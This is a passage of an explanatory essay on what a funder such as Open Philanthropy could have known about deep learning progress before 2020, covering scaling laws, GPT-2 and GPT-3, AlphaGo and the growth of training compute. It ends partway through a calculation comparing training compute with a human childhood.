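# What a funder could have known about deep learning progress before 2020

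## What does it mean to say that funders moved toward AI too slowly?

A longtermist funder is a donor or foundation that gives great weight to the long-run future and so funds work on catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It also works on malaria, lead poisoning and the welfare of farm animals, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), describes in his annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

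Open Philanthropy began work on AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were active in the field, according to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Critics say it still moved too slowly. Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, improved quickly through the 2010s, and they think a funder that cared about the long run should have seen where it was heading and spent accordingly. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what an outsider could have known before 2020, when two papers from OpenAI made the evidence much easier to interpret.

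### Networks, parameters and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, applies a simple formula to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights make up most of the network's parameters and start out random. Training adjusts the parameters automatically, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. A computer feeds a batch of examples through the network, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats the process with the next batch.

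A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its error score, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14 percent. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

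Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it for language models as about six operations per parameter per token. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or some 3,650 petaflop/s-days. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, by the estimate in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. The largest training runs of 2025 likely passed 10^26 operations, roughly 300 times GPT-3's total, according to the report discussed in Inside Privacy's *International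 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### What changed in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, posted their paper in January 2020. They had trained many language models, mainly transformers (a network design from 2017), on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The team measured how the loss depended on model size, on data and on compute when the other two were not holding it back. Each time they found a power law: multiply the input by a fixed factor, and the loss changes by a fixed factor too. For the number of parameters N the fit was

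L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The exponent for data was 0.095, and for compute, spent in the best way, 0.050. These are small numbers. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20).

The compute trend was remarkably regular, holding over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The practical advice was to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues revised that advice in 2022, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes, but the idea of a predictable curve remained.

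Kaplan and colleagues were cautious about how far the trend would continue. They had no solid theory of why the scaling laws held. Their equations contradicted one another beyond about 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, so they expected the trend to break at or before that point. GPT-3's training compute later came within a factor of three of that estimate. Kaplan and colleagues also did not know whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about, and they warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

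GPT-3 tested both doubts. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept nearly the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but made it 117 times larger, with 175 billion parameters against 1.5 billion. The loss stayed close to the predicted curve for two more orders of magnitude of compute. The more important result was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text that a user types in. Until then, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was to train it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt, added a new question and left the parameters unchanged. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 71.2 percent this way, against 68.0 percent for the best system trained specifically for the task. *The AI Index 2021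 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2.

Arithmetic shows how unevenly such abilities can appear as models grow. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80 percent of three-digit ones. The next model down, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit problems right and less than 10 percent on everything harder. Memorization explains little of this, since a search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17. A reader could not have predicted from the loss curve alone at what model size the jump would come. GPT-3 still could not restore a word spelled backwards, and it made only slight progress on a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another.

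From June 2020, anyone could read about a measured trend, a test of it far beyond the original range, and an example of new abilities appearing as models grew. These made up most of the public argument for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making simple neural networks much larger, with more data and compute, is enough for broad abilities to appear. Earlier readers had to piece the argument together from scattered sources, so 2020 is a sensible dividing line.

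The essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper went up "to no fanfare" and that the consensus was disappointment. Even Gwern, one of the scaling hypothesis's keenest advocates, had expected the curves to be bending by 100 billion parameters, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues mention other researchers who had argued that same year, from a small gain on one benchmark, that making models further orders of magnitude larger was the wrong approach. Since specialists still disagreed this much in the spring of 2020, a grantmaker's doubts in 2017 need no special explanation.

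### Three complaints in one phrase

"Too slowly" can mean that a funder's beliefs changed too slowly, that its money moved too slowly, or that the money went to the wrong things. Critics often make all three complaints at once, though evidence for one may not support another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, makes the bluntest version of the complaint about beliefs in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He argues that Open Philanthropy and its intellectual allies had bad timelines (probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive), put the odds of ruin too low, and let these views control the funding. His main evidence is a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, with a median about 30 years away. Testing the complaint requires comparing dated probabilities with the evidence available at the time. Learning curves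 and compute figures are evidence about timelines, but very weak evidence about the odds of ruin, which depend on whether people can control such systems, so someone who read every paper of the 2010s correctly could still have put those odds at 1 percent or 90 percent.

Judging the complaint about money requires grant dates, budgets and some idea of what more money could have bought. Open Philanthropy has conceded part of the complaint. Berger writes that it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, a rate he calls "too slow" and blames on trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) repeats the admission while appealing to other donors. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, adds that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found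 surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. But these admissions concern recent spending, when the evidence was far stronger than in 2017. In his review, Berger also calls the organization's 2016 view of AI, and the grants it made on that view, "very prescient". He is judging his own employer, but his two judgments are consistent because they concern different years.

Sources differ on how much Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI timelines affected its spending. Cotra says in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that an arrival date of 2032 rather than 2050 would matter to the organization's priorities. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who had some knowledge of the organization's thinking beyond the public record, accepts the 30-year median but doubts that it made much difference to technical grants. The commenter says people almost always preferred to act on the scenarios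 in which AI comes soon, because those are the easiest to influence. If so, a funder could have been slow to change its beliefs and still have spent at about the right rate. Yudkowsky applies a stricter test, which is whether anyone with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the odds of ruin had real power over large sums. He gives no credit for tolerating dissent.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is a much-discussed case in the complaint that funders backed the wrong things. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the interviewer asks Karnofsky, then the funder's co-chief executive, whether he regrets it. Judging the grant requires evidence about who else wanted the money, what they would have done with it, and what the funder expected in return. A donor who understood early that scale would work might have avoided OpenAI for fear of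 speeding it up, or might have paid more to be closely involved, so learning faster would not by itself have led to the grants that critics now prefer.

### Whose knowledge counts

The ex ante standard is to judge a decision only by what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, makes this difficult. It helps to distinguish what the funder knew from what it could easily have learned and what only laboratory insiders knew.

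Part of what the funder knew is documented. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, would be developed within 20 years. He based this view on a large number of undocumented conversations. The technical advisers he spoke with most were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all fairly junior researchers at the time and close friends of his. Nobody can recover those conversations in full, so the public documents probably understate what he had heard.

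A funder could have cheaply learned what was in published papers and what a competent assistant could work out from them in a few weeks. For example, the AlexNet paper states that training took five to six days on two graphics chips of a named model. Multiplying that time by the chips' combined speed, and then by one third because programs typically achieve about a third of that speed, gives about 0.006 petaflop/s-days of compute. OpenAI's analysts made similar estimates for a series of well-known systems, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three, and confirmed most of them with the researchers who had built the systems. A funder could have paid somebody to do the same in 2016, but it is harder to say whether it had any reason then to ask for that particular estimate.

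Only insiders knew the results of unpublished training runs, the plans for the next ones and how confident their colleagues were. Some of this reached outsiders. Amodei is an author of both OpenAI papers of 2020. Kaplan and colleagues thank Cotra, along with Olah and nine others, for discussions and comments on drafts, so at least one person at Open Philanthropy probably knew of the scaling laws before the public did. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post also recalls a confidential talk in 2018, at which people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely, or treated as senior advisers, wanted to take short timelines seriously. They asked for secrecy because they feared that open discussion would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. This account is one person's memory of one event. Still, because it had contacts of this kind, Open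 Philanthropy faces a stricter test than a donor with none. But inside knowledge should count against it only if there is evidence that the knowledge reached the people who decided on grants.

The main events up to May 2020, in order:

- 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest.
- 2015: Open Philanthropy begins work on AI safety.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
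- May 2016: Karnofsky publishes the 10 percent estimate.
- September 2016: Karnofsky explains a change of mind about AI risk in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*.
- May 2017: Katja Grace and colleagues release a survey of AI researchers' forecasts.
- June 2017: Google researchers introduce the transformer.
- October 2017: DeepMind presents AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games.
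- December 2017: Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu publish power-law learning curves for several tasks.
- 16 May 2018: OpenAI releases its analysis of training compute, the subject of Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) a day later.
- July 2018: Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examines what would follow if that growth went on.
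- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues post their scaling laws.
- 28 May 2020: Brown and colleagues post the GPT-3 paper.

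## What did AlphaGo and GPT-2 show at the time?

Before 2020, people outside the laboratories followed AI mostly through a few famous systems, each with a record score. How surprising a record is depends on the scores that came before it. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a small group that researches the future of AI, extend the earlier trend to the date of a new result and calculate how many years early the result came. They record only jumps of more than ten years. They find that nuclear weapons came about 7,000 years early, measured by energy released per weight of explosive.

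### AlexNet and the fall in image errors

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. Starting in 2010, its organizers ran a yearly contest for programs that name the object in a picture. Every entry in 2010 and 2011 got at least 25 percent of the images wrong. In 2012 AlexNet got 16.4 percent wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this improvement equaled three years of progress at the earlier pace when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. All three figures are below ten years, but they rely on a trend line through only two earlier contests, which is weak evidence.

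By 2015 the best programs had an error rate below 4 percent, while a person who had practiced the task got about 5 percent wrong. The AI Index (2019) also gives 2015 as the year a method first beat human performance. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that these programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, whereas draughts programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

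Even so, careful people could read the same numbers as a slowdown. In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, wrote that image recognition was leveling off, then added a correction noting that accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink near that limit. On a logarithmic scale of error, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line with a jump in 2012. A month later Constantin (2017), in *More on Progress in Image Recognition*, plotted six image benchmarks this way and found a rising trend in all but perhaps one. By then deep learning clearly worked very well on images and, since about 2011, on speech, but success at labeling photographs gave little evidence about whether it would work on anything like reasoning.

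### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program cannot look far ahead by trying every sequence of moves. In 1997 the best program could beat an 11-year-old only with an 11-stone head start. By the early 2010s the best programs played like strong amateurs, but none had beaten a professional without a head start. Around 2014 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, started work on AlphaGo, which combined two neural networks with a search through possible moves.

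The policy network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from games by human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on positions from self-played games, each paired with the game's winner.

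During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to explore a tree of possible continuations. From each position s it followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the average result so far of the lines of play that include the move, P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for a plausible move that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often. The search therefore starts with moves that a good player might consider and relies increasingly on their results. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. It used this score to update every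 move on the path, and after many thousands of repetitions it played the move it had tried most.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Bart Selman, a computer scientist quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), called the program the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search. He considered it a bigger advance in AI methods than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

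AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, dropped the human games. It had a single network with two outputs, move probabilities p and an expected result v, and it began with random play. For every move in its games against itself, it ran a search guided by the current network. The search produced better move probabilities, π, than the network alone, and the game eventually produced a result z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

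(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls the network's forecast toward the actual result, and the second pulls its move choices toward those of the search. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and so on.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days, using about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute by OpenAI's estimate. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that this network won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie, the top-ranked human, in May 2017. The method therefore turned out not to need human games for training, although it had seemed that it might always need them.

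In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used nearly the same procedure for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess it passed Stockfish, then the leading program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. It then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had played with poor settings. A year later DeepMind published the results of a longer match under better conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

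### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

The common claim that experts thought a win like AlphaGo's was ten years away rests largely on a remark by Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone and guessed in 2014 that it might take ten years. Nobody had surveyed Go programmers properly, and other people expected the win sooner. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, gave it five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in playing strength and found that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years. Progress then slowed, so someone who repeated this in 2014 would probably have predicted a later date.

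None of the 21 case studies that AI Impacts completed covers Go, so they don't measure the size of AlphaGo's jump. The AI Impacts study of chess found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. For Go, Grace reports only how long progress took. Programs needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman, which is compatible with slow progress followed by a sudden jump.

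Elo ratings give a rough measure of AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) on average. AlphaGo on a single computer won all but one of about 500 games against other programs, which implies a lead of nearly 1,100 points, larger than the gap between a club player and a grandmaster in chess. However, some of those programs were already out of date. Facebook's program and a new version of Zen, a Japanese program, had both improved quickly in the preceding months by adding neural networks.

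More hardware also made AlphaGo stronger. In DeepMind's tests, its rating rose from about 2,200 on its weakest set-up to more than 3,000 on its strongest, though the returns diminished quickly. The version that ran on many computers had about 22 times as many graphics chips as the single-computer version and won 77 percent of their games, a lead of only about 210 points. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose analysis Constantin cites, argued that AlphaGo was not much of a surprise after allowing for the extra hardware, data and effort.

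Effort may be the most important of these. DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people to a problem that usually had only one or two people working on it at a time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky that people overestimate AlphaGo's jump, because a field with so little investment leaves easy gains for the first team with money. Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. He points out that AlphaGo added few new ideas to earlier technology and still "broke trends on Go performance", so smooth progress in ideas need not produce smooth progress in ability.

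Both arguments can be right, and they have much the same implications for a funder. AlphaGo probably came a few years early because a rich laboratory decided to try. Trend lines drawn from the work of hobbyists and small academic teams would not predict that kind of decision. Before AlphaGo, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) had found mostly gradual improvement, with better algorithms contributing 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, has a copy on its server, so Open Philanthropy had probably seen this work. But in May 2016, two months after the Lee Sedol match, Karnofsky wrote that extrapolating trends gave him little basis for predicting transformative AI. That seems reasonable, since it is hard even now to say how far AlphaGo departed from the trend in computer Go.

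### From one game to many

Go is unusually well suited to machine learning. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and easily play millions of games. Every game ends with a clear winner, which provides an unambiguous reward for training. A program that manages a hospital or does chemistry research has neither advantage. It cannot try a treatment a million times, and people may disagree for years about whether a decision was good. A skeptic in 2016 could therefore accept everything DeepMind had reported and still think general AI was very far off.

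Constantin's January 2017 survey, one of the better attempts by an outsider to graph progress across the whole field, found that deep learning had beaten the earlier trend in images and speech but not clearly in strategy games or language. She saw no evidence that current methods would soon lead to general AI. She also quoted Brundage's distinction between general methods for building narrow systems, which the field had, and general methods for building general systems, which it did not.

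Part of Constantin's evidence went out of date within the year. She cited Giraffe, a deep-learning chess program from 2015 with a rating of 2,412, about the level of ordinary chess programs in the late 1990s, though she allowed that such programs might improve. In January 2018, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* put AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. Ratings from different pools of players are not strictly comparable, but a gain of about 1,000 points in two years is too large for that to explain.

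AlphaZero was modestly better than the best existing chess programs. Princeton CITP put Stockfish's rating at about 3,400 and the usual rate of progress at 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was only about two years ahead. Perfect play might rate around 3,600, which left little room for a larger lead. The method's breadth was new. Chess programmers had spent decades writing chess knowledge into their programs, and AlphaZero overtook those programs with a procedure that also worked for Go and shogi.

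AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses the claim that AlphaZero was a sudden jump in the ability to play several games with one system. The group had not investigated the claim, and asks whether anyone had seriously tried to improve that ability before. If nobody had, a jump would not mean much. AlphaZero's breadth was also limited. It used one training procedure, but each game needed its own training run and its own network, so the chess network could not play Go. This still fits Brundage's description of a general method for building narrow systems.

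The next two systems tested whether the approach would work outside board games. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a team video game with hidden information and matches of about 45 minutes. It lost to professionals in August 2018, then beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play against itself. The 2019 match used a restricted version of the game, with 17 of its more than 100 characters. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then trained against a league of other versions of itself. It beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches that DeepMind revealed in January 2019, but lost a live game to one of them when it had to move the camera as a person does. By October 2019 it ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. AI Impacts estimates that StarCraft programs took about 20 years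 to go from beginner to high professional level.

These results weakened the skeptic's case but did not remove it. Neither game lets a player see everything, and neither can be searched as easily as Go. In November 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules to plan with, by learning its own model of the game. But all these programs still needed a simulator to practice in and a score to aim for, and some needed centuries of simulated practice. For a funder, they were good evidence that large laboratories could master almost any game they chose, but much weaker evidence about work where mistakes have serious consequences and success has no clear score.

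### Language models before GPT-2

Deep learning was weaker at language than in other areas. In 2017, Constantin found that the best program for recognizing paraphrases did not use deep learning, and neither did the programs that matched the average US college applicant on SAT analogies. Neural networks had not produced a sudden improvement in question answering. They had brought little improvement in the standard automatic scores for translation, although people rated Google's new neural system much more highly than its old one. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the skeptical blogger nost also recalls noticing in 2017 that neural networks could not handle language the way they handled images.

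In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, a transformer with 117 million parameters. It first learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books and was then trained briefly on each task, a step known as fine-tuning. GPT-1 set records on 9 of the 12 tasks OpenAI tested. In October Google introduced BERT, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Its larger version had 340 million parameters and set records on 11 tasks, some by wide margins.

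Most specialists learned from BERT that they could take a model already trained on a great deal of text, fine-tune it on a few thousand examples and beat systems designed by hand for the task. This made language models useful very quickly, but it did not obviously suggest building much larger ones. nost argues that most of the advance came with the smallest of the new models, including the basic version of BERT and the smallest GPT-2, and that larger versions were mainly more reliable at what the small ones already did well.

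### What GPT-2 could do

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, 2019) explains the reasoning behind it. Machine learning systems typically need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize. If each task counts as one example, a system that is good at tasks in general might need hundreds or thousands of training sets, and people cannot keep building those by hand. But ordinary web text already contains questions with answers, articles with summaries and sentences with translations, so a model that learns to predict it well might also learn some of these tasks.

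Radford and colleagues trained four models on about 8 million web pages and tested them without fine-tuning. The largest model set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction. The table includes two of these tests. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles. It is scored by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which is usually hard to guess without following the whole passage.

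| Model | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 37.5 | 46.0% |
| 345 million parameters | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| 762 million parameters | 22.1 | 60.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 17.5 | 63.2% |
| Best earlier system | 18.3 | 59.2% |

GPT-2's results on more practical tasks ranged from respectable to terrible. It scored 55 out of 100 on a test of answering questions about a passage. This matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, but the best fine-tuned systems were close to the human score of 89. Its summaries of news articles, prompted by adding "TL;DR:" after the text, were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its English-to-French translations scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5,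 against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly when it had no passage to consult.

These results were too weak for a useful product, but the comparison between models of different sizes was more interesting. The smallest answered at most 1 percent of the factual questions correctly, and the team suggested that small size had been a major reason for such poor results. GPT-2's ability to translate was accidental, because the team had tried to remove pages in other languages from the training data and left only a trace of French.

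### Reactions in 2019

OpenAI at first released only the smallest GPT-2 model, citing the risk that people would use the larger ones for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released the next size in May, the third in August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because of this staged release, much of the public argument was about whether OpenAI was being responsible or seeking publicity, and the results got less attention.

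The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was one of the most enthusiastic commentators on GPT-2. In a February 2019 essay, Alexander presented it as a step toward general intelligence, arguing that it had learned to translate and summarize without being designed to, and that this mattered more than how badly it did both. The essay was a reply to a machine learning researcher who had written to Alexander to dismiss GPT-2 as a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. The same month, Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, complained of "mass hysteria" in the press over what Lipton considered ordinary progress.

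Constantin, who had found little progress in language two years earlier, took a position between these. She wrote that GPT-2's text easily passed for human writing when skimmed, but not when read carefully. This disturbed her mainly because people skim so much of what they read.

These people had seen the same samples and scores, and they reasonably disagreed about whether to judge GPT-2 by its current level or by how its abilities had appeared. A funder interested in the next 20 years had good reason to focus on how the abilities had appeared, though in early 2019 its only evidence would have been one family of four models.

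### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

A careful reader of the GPT-2 paper could have worked out that an even larger model would predict text better. The four GPT-2 models did about as well on new web pages as on the pages they had trained on, which suggested that more could be learned from the same data. Prediction also improved regularly with size. The natural logarithm of the WikiText-103 perplexity falls from 3.62 for the smallest model to 2.86 for the largest, which has 13 times as many parameters. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.09, not far from the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported eleven months later. A reader could have done this calculation in February 2019, although four models from one laboratory would have been weak evidence for a law.

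The same reader could have made a fair guess at some of GPT-3's scores. LAMBADA accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling of size between the two smallest GPT-2 models, then by about 4 and 3 over the next two steps up in size. GPT-3 was nearly seven doublings larger than GPT-2. Assuming 3 more points per doubling, the reader would have predicted about 84 percent, or about 71 percent if each gain were a quarter smaller than the last. GPT-3 scored 76 percent without examples, under slightly different rules.

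Neither forecaster would have learned much about what such a model could be used for. GPT-2's results do not include three-digit addition, for example. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt was barely visible. For translation and factual questions, the GPT-2 team put sample pairs in the prompt to show the model what they wanted, but they did not report whether more examples produced better answers. The team was also unsure whether GPT-2's extra size could make up for BERT's advantage of reading text in both directions.

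A reader could not have learned from the GPT-2 paper that OpenAI would pay for a model more than 100 times larger within 15 months. The best public clue came in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company.

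## What did the growth of training compute imply?

Someone who expected larger language models to be better still had to guess whether anyone would pay to train them. The best public evidence was *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's analysis from May 2018. It showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. This was probably the best-known number about AI progress before GPT-3. Some readers concluded that very capable AI was close, and others that progress would soon slow.

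### How OpenAI estimated the trend

Few papers reported their training compute, so Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who wrote the analysis, had to work it out. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and each step counts as two operations. Training on an image takes about three times as much work as just processing it, because the computer must also calculate the change to each parameter. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is

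1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations,

or about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI rounds a little differently and gets 0.0054. Where a paper lacked such detail, they worked from the chips and the training time instead, which for AlexNet gives nearly the same answer, 0.0058. Other estimates were shakier. For Google's 2016 translation system, Amodei and Hernandez assumed that the production version had taken between 10 and 100 times as much training as the published one, and multiplied by about 32. But even an error of that size would not hide a trend that covered a factor of 300,000.

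That factor is the increase in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. It amounts to roughly 18 doublings in the 61 months from September 2012 to October 2017, or one every 3.4 months. If compute had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of computer hardware, it would have risen only about sixfold. In a November 2019 addendum, OpenAI found that compute had grown at roughly that slower pace from 1959 to 2012.

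Most of the rise came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and a smaller part came from better chips. Until 2014, most of the systems trained on one to eight graphics chips. Over the next two years, the large ones used 10 to 100, and adding more brought little benefit. New training methods and Google's specialized chips then raised that limit.

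Amodei and Hernandez picked 15 systems that were well known and had used a lot of compute for their time. Their list does not include the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, which was introduced in a 2017 paper. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total, and it appears only in an appendix on notable results that needed little compute. Someone who followed the largest training runs in 2017 would have been watching Go systems rather than the transformer.

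Amodei and Hernandez thought that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so there was a lot of room for growth. But they expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips, and physics to limit the efficiency of each one. They concluded only that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won’t continue in the short term". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further. Carey notes that he told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing types of hardware.

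### When would the money run out?

In July 2018 Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how long anyone could afford this growth. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years. The price of computing was falling far more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 years on the long-run trend and every 12 years on the recent one, so most of the growth had to come from higher spending. Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Correcting a small error in the formula, by subtracting the yearly rates (1/0.97 − 1/12 and 1/0.97 − 1/4), gives 1.05 to 1.3 years. This shortens Carey's time limits by 7 or 8 percent but does not change the conclusions.

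Carey estimated the starting point, AlphaGo Zero's cost, at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Renting the same chips from Google for the final run alone would have cost about $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of the public price.

Carey set the end point at the most that anyone might spend on a single experiment. Amazon and Google each had a research and development budget of about $20 billion a year. The US government could perhaps spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of national output, about the same share as the Manhattan Project. Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 tenfold steps. At 1.1 to 1.4 years per step, that takes roughly four years.

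| Who pays | Most they could spend on one experiment | How long the trend could last |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 5 to 6 years |
| The US government, if new hardware made compute a further 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8 to 10 years |

These upper limits are generous, since a company would have to spend its whole research budget on one experiment to reach them. For the trend to last much more than a decade, the economy would have to grow about tenfold every year.

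### Comparison with a human childhood

Carey also asked what the trend would reach before it ended. Suppose an AI system learned as efficiently as a person does, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. Enough compute to simulate a brain for 18 years should then let it solve about the same range of problems as an 18-year-old. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the operations per second needed to simulate a brain, with a median of 10^18, which equals 1,000 petaflop/s. Eighteen years is 6,570 days, so the childhood comes to

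1,000 petaflop/s × 6,570 days ≈ 6.6 million petaflop/s-days,

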